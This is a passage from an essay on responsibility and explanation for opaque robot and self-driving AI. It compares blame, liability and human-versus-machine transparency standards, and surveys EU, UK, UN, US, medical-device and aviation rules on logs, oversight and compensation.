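Opacity interferes most with the duty to explain. The maker of an end-to-end policy can describe what it trained the robot to do and admit that a particular movement was wrong, but it may be unable to say what caused that movement. As Kroll insists, the maker can still explain its own decisions, such as why it launched the robot and what it tested beforehand.

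Opacity interferes less with blame, because blame depends on what people knew and did beforehand. Investigators can learn that from emails, test results and design documents without interpreting the weights. The NTSB, for example, faulted Uber's operator and safety culture without having to explain the classifier. A company may even deserve more blame if it deployed a policy that it knew it couldn't adequately check. But opacity can also protect a careless company. If engineers ignored a known shortcut and nobody can show that it caused the accident, we can blame them for taking the risk but can't confidently blame them for the injury.

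Opacity need not affect the duty to pay. If the owner has to pay for whatever its robot hits, the victim only has to show that the robot hit her. If she has to prove that the software was defective, she could lose the case because the software is opaque.

### People don't know their own reasons either

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) worry that people hold machines to a standard of transparency that humans don't meet. People are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Prejudicial publicity appears to influence even judges about as much as it influences jurors. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence, but the process that weighted them remains hidden.

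Experiments on *choice blindness* show that people can misreport their reasons. In a study published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but in some trials they used sleight of hand to substitute the other one. People usually failed to notice. They explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and sometimes mentioned features that only this face had.

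This evidence is also a problem for Matthias's argument. If we could hold someone responsible only for behaviour whose causes we understood, people would rarely be responsible even for their own actions.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out and opposes an argument by Zerilli and colleagues. The argument's first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

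Whether the first premise holds for robots depends on who is asking. An investigator with an exact replay can test a robot's reasons far better than a human driver's. A bystander will find a robot's mistake harder to explain than a human driver's, because people are familiar with the ways people fail. If a human driver passes a school bus, she was probably distracted, in a hurry or unable to see the lights, but few people would have guessed that Pomerleau's network was following the grass.

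The second premise is doubtful because a robot's policy can control thousands of machines. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions also affect millions, and that the standard should rise with the stakes for people and machines alike. But by that rule, the policy for a whole fleet should meet a very high standard, because it is more like the traffic rules for a city than one driver's decisions. They also reject the argument that machines need more scrutiny because nobody can punish them. Although they say a machine has no bad motives for punishment to restrain, the company that sells it may have some.

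They would be satisfied with the kind of explanation people give each other, such as "Mary stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house." A machine might tell a driver that she would have received the cheapest insurance if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. This is a good explanation because someone can check it by changing the percentage. They also recommend estimating how much weight a system gave each factor in cases similar to the one being explained. This is riskier because LIME, which works this way, failed to reveal a racist rule that Slack and colleagues had hidden from it.

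Zerilli and colleagues concede that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for two kinds of situation. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people accept less explanation from humans because they mistakenly believe they understand how humans decide. This mistake may be the source of the double standard, but asking more of machines could still be justified.

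### Aspirin and lithium

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors often use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilizes mood. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than about why, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models "a lethal prejudice".

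Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. Doctors have to interpret its output, and may ignore or misuse what they don't understand. A less accurate system they can understand could therefore do more good. This reply matters less for a robot that acts by itself, because nobody has to interpret its output before it moves. But that independence is also a reason for caution. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides in medicine, found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all unexplainable medical AI.

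London is right that careful testing can justify using something nobody understands. But a clinical trial tests what happens when doctors give patients the drug, whereas accuracy on past records doesn't show what happens when someone acts on a prediction. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients.

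Unlike aspirin, a robot's software also changes over time, and each new release is a bit like a new drug, as Waymo's release of August 2025 showed. Testing every release properly takes a lot of work. If a policy makes no errors in *n* independent encounters, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 encounters without an error. A fleet that encounters 5,000 school buses a week would need about 60 weeks. Simulation is quicker, but its results depend on how accurately the simulator models real encounters.

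### Was the remote assistant a crumple zone?

When something goes wrong with an automated system, people may blame someone who had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and this person absorbs the blame in a way that protects the technology and the company behind it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention the related risk that a culpability gap could feed people's desire for a scapegoat.

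The remote assistant who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about an Austin school bus might be in this position. The agent made a mistake and may have been careless. But the agent could only answer the software's question, and even the correct answer, "Yes", might not have kept the car stopped. Waymo designed a system in which a car could pass a loading school bus after one person's mistaken "No".

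In Matthias's account, a manual makes operators responsible because they can learn from it what the machine will do, which gives them control. A car that asks its operator a yes-or-no question could make the operator responsible without giving them much control.

Two tests would help to divide the blame. Investigators could replay the encounter with the answer "Yes" and see whether the car stays. They could also show the same images, for the same length of time, to 100 other agents. If two of them get it wrong, the mistake was probably the original agent's own. If 40 do, the main fault lies with the images, the wording or the time allowed, which are all Waymo's responsibility.

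Uber's operator in Tempe had more control, because she could have braked. But Uber's system delayed its own braking without alerting her. Even if she deserves much of the blame, she may also have taken some of the blame that belonged to Uber.

### Two robots and the same injury

Suppose two delivery robots from different companies each run into a child on a pavement and break the child's leg.

The first robot runs a program that anyone can read in a minute. It brakes only for obstacles taller than 1.2 metres, because an engineer copied that rule from a warehouse robot, and nobody tested it with children. The second robot runs a trained neural network. Its maker limited its speed, paid for an outside audit and recorded 300,000 encounters with children without a collision. After the accident, the engineers replay the log, erase objects from the images and examine the network's activations,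 but can't work out why the robot didn't stop.

The first company can fully explain its accident, and the explanation is also the evidence against it. The second company can't explain its accident but seems to have done little wrong. Both children have a broken leg and, it seems fair to say, the same claim to compensation. The second accident resembles the collapse of a carefully built bridge, and it is the only one of the two that might count as a responsibility gap.

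But the second company isn't fully cleared of blame. Its tests showed only that the collision rate was probably below one in 100,000. If its robots encounter 3,000 children a day, a rate just below that limit would mean about one collision a month. The company could have calculated this before the launch. Whether it should still have launched depends on things like how many children the vans it replaced used to injure, and how much more testing it could reasonably have done.

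The first company can correct the height and test the robot with children. The second doesn't know what to correct, so it could slow its robots down further, keep them away from schools or carry on as before. If it carries on and a robot hits another child in the same way, the company can no longer claim it couldn't have foreseen this kind of accident, even if it still can't explain either accident.

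## What regulators demand of opaque robots

A company that can't explain why its robot hit a child may still have broken no law. Legislators in Europe, Britain and the US rarely demand the reason for a robot's movement. Most of what they demand falls into five groups:

- a reason for one decision
- a record of what the robot sensed and did
- evidence, usually from tests, that the robot is safe enough to use
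- human oversight, meaning a person who can monitor the robot and stop it
- compensation for the people it injures, whatever the reason

### Who can demand an explanation?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to giving people a right to ask why an AI system did what it did. Under Article 86, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from an organisation that used an AI system in a decision about them. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

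Someone hit by a robot arm can hardly ever use this right. It covers only AI systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, except those for critical infrastructure. A warehouse packer dismissed because an AI system gave them a low rating could demand an explanation, but a packer whose wrist was broken by the warehouse's robot could not. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have little practical effect even within its scope, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar one.

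It isn't clear whether anyone can use the right yet. It took effect on 2 August 2026, but it applies only to "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027. A company could argue that none of its systems count as high-risk until then, so the right doesn't apply to them.

### Logs and stop buttons in the AI Act

Articles 12, 13 and 14 of the AI Act apply to the system itself rather than to individual decisions. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the full Act with this year's changes marked.

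Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't list what a robot must record. So a maker could probably comply with a log that omits the random seed and can't be used for an exact replay.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that explains its output. A maker whose network can't provide this information could argue that the last requirement doesn't apply. For a robot arm, a warning that it may reach for an object's usual place could be more useful than a saliency map.

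Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it with a button or something similar. A stop button works however opaque the policy is, but only if there is time to press it. If an overseer takes a second to react, an arm moving at one metre per second travels a metre in that time. This kind of oversight is better suited to slow problems, such as an arm that keeps reaching for the wrong shelf.

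None of these three articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. AI in a regulated product is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself.

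The amendment also changed what counts as a safety component. AI that only improves performance or convenience doesn't have a safety function. But a component still qualifies if its failure endangers people, so a network that controls a box-packing robot probably qualifies if its failure could make the robot's arm hit someone.

A model of robot already on sale before the deadline stays exempt until its maker significantly changes its design. This rule is hard to apply to a learned policy, because an update can change every weight in the network without changing the architecture, and it is unclear under the amendment whether that counts as a change of design. If it doesn't count, a robot could behave quite differently in 2030 than it did in 2028 and still be exempt.

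### How robot arms left the AI Act

Annex I of the Act sorts product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to AI in products covered by Section A laws. Nearly all of those rules don't apply to AI in products covered by Section B laws, and legislators are supposed to write equivalent rules into those laws instead.

Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when the Omnibus moved it to Section B. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French workplace safety body EUROGIP, describes the practical effect as excluding machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations. That is accurate for now, but the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which must reflect the Act's rules on logging, transparency, oversight and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when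 the Act's own rules would have reached factory robots. The move may therefore not reduce the duties that apply to these robots, but nobody can be sure until the Commission writes the requirements.

Medical devices stayed in Section A. A surgical robot with high-risk AI will therefore have to meet Articles 12 to 14 directly from August 2028, unless the Commission limits some duties because medical device law already provides equivalent protection.

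The Machinery Regulation's own rules apply from 20 January 2027. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy, the control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. A separate log of safety software versions must be kept for five years.

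These rules could miss the decision an investigator cares about most. Suppose a trained network moves a robot's arm, and a simple light beam stops it when someone comes too close. The light beam is the safety system, so the maker may have to log why the beam did or didn't stop the arm, but not why the network moved it. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights stay fixed after training. The logs exist only to show national authorities that the machine complies, so the regulation doesn't give an injured worker a right to see them.

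### An injured worker and an arm nobody can explain

Such a worker would do better under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for injuries their defective products cause, even if they weren't careless. It treats software as a product. Member states had to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products placed on the market after 8 December.

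Suppose a robot arm reaches the market in January 2027. In March it swings out of its marked area in a warehouse and breaks a packer's wrist. The maker replays the log and gets the same swing, but can't work out why the arm's neural network produced it. The packer sues the maker, though she may also be able to claim from her employer's accident insurance.

She normally has to prove that the arm was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Her medical records prove the damage. To prove the other two, she first asks for evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a security video of the swing, the court must order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. This could include the log, the software version, test results and reports of similar incidents. The court can protect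 trade secrets, and it can require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form.

If the maker holds back evidence it should disclose, the court presumes that the arm was defective. This presumption doesn't apply if the maker fails to disclose an explanation because it doesn't have one. It is less clear whether a court could order the maker to run new counterfactual tests, because the duty to disclose concerns evidence "at the defendant's disposal".

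A product is defective if it isn't as safe as a person is entitled to expect or as the law requires, so the packer doesn't have to identify a fault in the network. The court also presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use, and an arm that swings out of its marked area looks like one. If the Machinery Regulation's rule on movement space applies to this arm, breaking that rule is another ground for presuming a defect. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury, because a broken wrist is the kind of injury a swinging arm typically causes.

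### What if the malfunction isn't obvious?

Now suppose the arm stayed inside its area and hit the packer's hand while she was reaching in to straighten a box, as the instructions allowed. Perhaps the arm moved normally and she misjudged it. The court can still presume a defect, the causal link or both if she shows that what she wants presumed is likely, and if proving it is excessively difficult for her, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.

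The claimant should be able to meet the condition about difficulty. The preamble to the European Union's Directive gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. It also treats a causal link as too complex if proving it would require her to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She doesn't have to explain how the network's opacity makes her case harder.

She also has to show that a defect is likely, because opacity alone is not enough to win the case. That requires evidence about the arm's behaviour. Suppose the disclosed records show two hand injuries per million hours with the arm's old software, and ten with the software it was running when it hit her. If the rates are based on enough injuries and nothing else changed, eight of every ten injuries under the new software would not have happened under the old software, so there is about an 80% chance that she would not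 have been injured without the change.

The maker could reasonably reply that, under the Directive, a product isn't defective solely because a better one exists, even if the better one is an earlier version. The packer could answer that nobody expects an update to make a robot five times as likely to injure them. A court would have to decide who is right, and the Directive doesn't give a number for "likely" either.

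### The maker's defences

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence that the arm was safe or that something else caused the injury, such as a log showing that a forklift pushed the arm. Saying that it doesn't know why the arm moved is not enough.

It could also argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. This is the defence in which opacity might help a maker most. The test is objective, however, so it doesn't matter what this particular maker knew. If trials with people reaching into the area would have revealed that the arm hits hands, the defect was discoverable, even if the reason for it wasn't. The defence is stronger for a swing that happens once in a billion movements and that no feasible test would have found. (Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.)

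A maker normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if it came from a software update within the maker's control. The maker also can't pay the injured packer less on the grounds that her employer had removed a fence, though her own carelessness could reduce the sum.

So the packer could receive full compensation without anybody learning why the arm moved, and the maker bears much of the financial burden of not knowing. Her biggest practical risk is delay. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, but the Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep the safety decision data for only one year. If she waits two years, the best evidence may have been lawfully deleted.

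### What a car has to record

Countries that belong to a 1958 UN agreement approve vehicles before sale and accept each other's approvals. Two existing UN regulations cover record-keeping. Regulation 157, for systems that keep a car in its lane, requires a log of when the system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. Regulation 160 requires a recorder that saves data such as speed and braking around a crash. Together, the records show whether the driver or the system was in control and what the car did, but not what its cameras captured.

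A broader regulation is on its way. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One version, Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. A notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, so it isn't in force in December 2026. (The EU already has its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).)

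The regulation's data rules go further than the older ones. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a correction proposed in April 2026 that would require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system first detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact, so this window would have covered everything from her first detection. It might not cover a mistake that harms nobody unless the mistake counts as a trigger. An exact replay also needs more than images.

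### A safety case for a network nobody can read

Regulation 185 relies more on a maker's safety management, a safety case and monitoring on the road than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. For example, a maker might claim that its car stops for school buses, argue that its tests cover every kind of encounter, and offer 300,000 successful tests as evidence.

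A maker can write a safety case without being able to read its network. But the argument that the tests cover every kind of encounter is hard to defend if nobody knows which cues the network uses. Pomerleau could have tested his Humvee on hundreds of roads with grass beside them and still not known how it would handle the bridge. Knowing the causal reasons for a network's decisions would make a safety case much more convincing, though it isn't required.

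Monitoring can also detect some unsafe behavior without explaining it, but it misses other kinds. In October 2026, the European Commission told a UN working group about research on warning signs of crashes, which used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the gap to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving. This means the measure rates a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. A regulator could use it to notice that a fleet has started following too closely, but not that a car has passed a school bus at a safe distance from everyone.

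Some governments think end-to-end systems may need extra rules. At the same October meeting, Japan said that these systems' decisions are hard to inspect, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the root causes of accidents are hard to find. It proposed that the group identify the issues, discuss possible requirements specific to these systems and then consider amendments. Later that month, the Netherlands instead suggested to another UN group that rules cover how companies manage their data, testing and model changes, without requiring special tests for AI or a new approval for every model update.

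The Dutch proposal is easier to carry out, since a regulator can inspect a company's procedures without having to interpret its network. Requiring fresh approval for every release could also delay fixes. But good procedures on paper would not guarantee that anyone caught a faulty release like Waymo's. Japan's approach is more promising for accident investigation if it leads to requiring makers to be able to reproduce what a network did. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group on AI in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, so binding rules on this probably won't come soon.

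### Britain names who must answer

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how each authorised self-driving vehicle drives. The vehicles must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents, with the aim of reducing future risks rather than assigning blame. It makes it an offence for companies to give false or misleading safety information.

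Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it needs further regulations, and the government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. A 2018 Act requires the insurer to compensate victims when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, so victims don't have to argue about software. The insurer can then pursue the manufacturer.

### America lets the maker certify itself

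In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no regulator approves the vehicles before sale. The standards cover things like brakes and mirrors, but not how well an automated system drives.

Tesla, for example, certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met every applicable standard. It began running a few of the cars commercially in Austin on 3 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the regulator opened an inquiry into the process and data behind that certification only that day, when the cars were already in service. The inquiry includes how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to the car.

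After that, the American system mostly responds to behaviour. A standing order, first issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, the most serious within five days. The order covers only crashes, so it doesn't apply when a car illegally passes a school bus and hits nobody. If a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it and fix it for free.

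A regulator can establish a defect without knowing its cause. In *United States v. General Motors*, a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle's performance record can be enough, without a finding about the engineering failure behind it. That rule suits opaque robots well, because if a fleet keeps driving past stopped school buses, the passes themselves can be the evidence. But a recall also needs a remedy, which is hard to judge without knowing the cause. NHTSA can ask for the cause in an investigation, as it did with Waymo.

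The US also takes part in the UN's work through a separate 1998 agreement. Under that agreement, countries that support a global regulation are expected to start a process to adopt all or part of it. If they find they can't, they explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). NHTSA is updating its own guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and data recording. The agency is taking comments until July 2027, and the guidance will be voluntary.

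### Surgical robots and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks most surgical robots before sale, usually by asking whether a new device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. Manufacturers answer with test results, and sometimes clinical data, rather than an account of each decision the software makes. Once the device is on sale, they must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. For devices that use machine learning, a maker can submit a plan for future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This is a sensible compromise between reviewing every update and reviewing none, although it works only for changes the maker can describe in advance. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also encourage makers to tell users how a device reaches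 its results, where that information is available, but this guidance is not binding.

Aviation regulators come closest to asking for reasons. A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats explainability as a goal in its own right and divides it by audience. Engineers and investigators need enough information to understand the system during development and after an incident, while a pilot needs a relevant explanation at the right moment and in the right amount of detail. A pilot with five seconds to act can't use an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read. In November 2025, EASA proposed a first step toward turning this work into formal guidance. The Omnibus separately obliges the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. This leaves the Commission room to adapt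 the requirements to aircraft instead of applying them as written.

### Which demands can an opaque robot meet?

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Reason for one decision | Record | Evidence of safety | Human oversight | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | In effect, but high-risk classification starts in December 2027 | Yes, for listed uses | No | No | No | No |
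| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | From December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products | No | Yes | In other articles | Yes | No |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027, with AI additions by August 2028 | No | Safety decisions | Yes | Partly | No |
| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 8 December 2026 | No | Disclosure of existing evidence | No | No | Yes |
| UN Regulations 157 and 160 | In force | No | Yes | Yes, in 157 | A driver who can take over, in 157 | No |
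| UN Regulation 185 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | No | Yes, with images | Safety case | Depends on the vehicle | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed, full scheme planned for 2027 | Inspectors can investigate | Yes | Yes | Depends on the vehicle | Under the 2018 Act |
| US vehicle safety law | In force | NHTSA can ask | Crash reports | Maker certifies | No general rule | Mostly state law |
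| FDA device rules | In force | No | Incident reports | Yes | Depends on the device | No |
| EASA's work on AI | Guidance and proposals | Explanations suited to the user | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Both a deep network and an evolved program can already meet the requirement to keep a record, because a recorder only has to save the program's inputs and outputs. A maker that wants to replay an accident should save more than most of these rules require. Either kind of program can also have a stop button, and its maker can pay compensation.

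It is harder to show that a large neural network is safe than a short evolved program. A maker can test both by running them many times, but with the short program the maker can sometimes also prove that a dangerous output is impossible. For a large network, the maker usually has to rely on test results and on simple limits outside the network, such as a maximum speed or a barrier that cuts the power.

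The two kinds of robot arm differ most in whether their makers can give a reason for a movement. The maker of an arm that runs on a short evolved formula with named inputs usually can. If the arm runs on a deep network, its maker can explain some movements, provided the log is good enough for a replay, but can't promise to explain every one. Of the regimes in the table, only Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation, and it doesn't apply to the movement of a robot arm.
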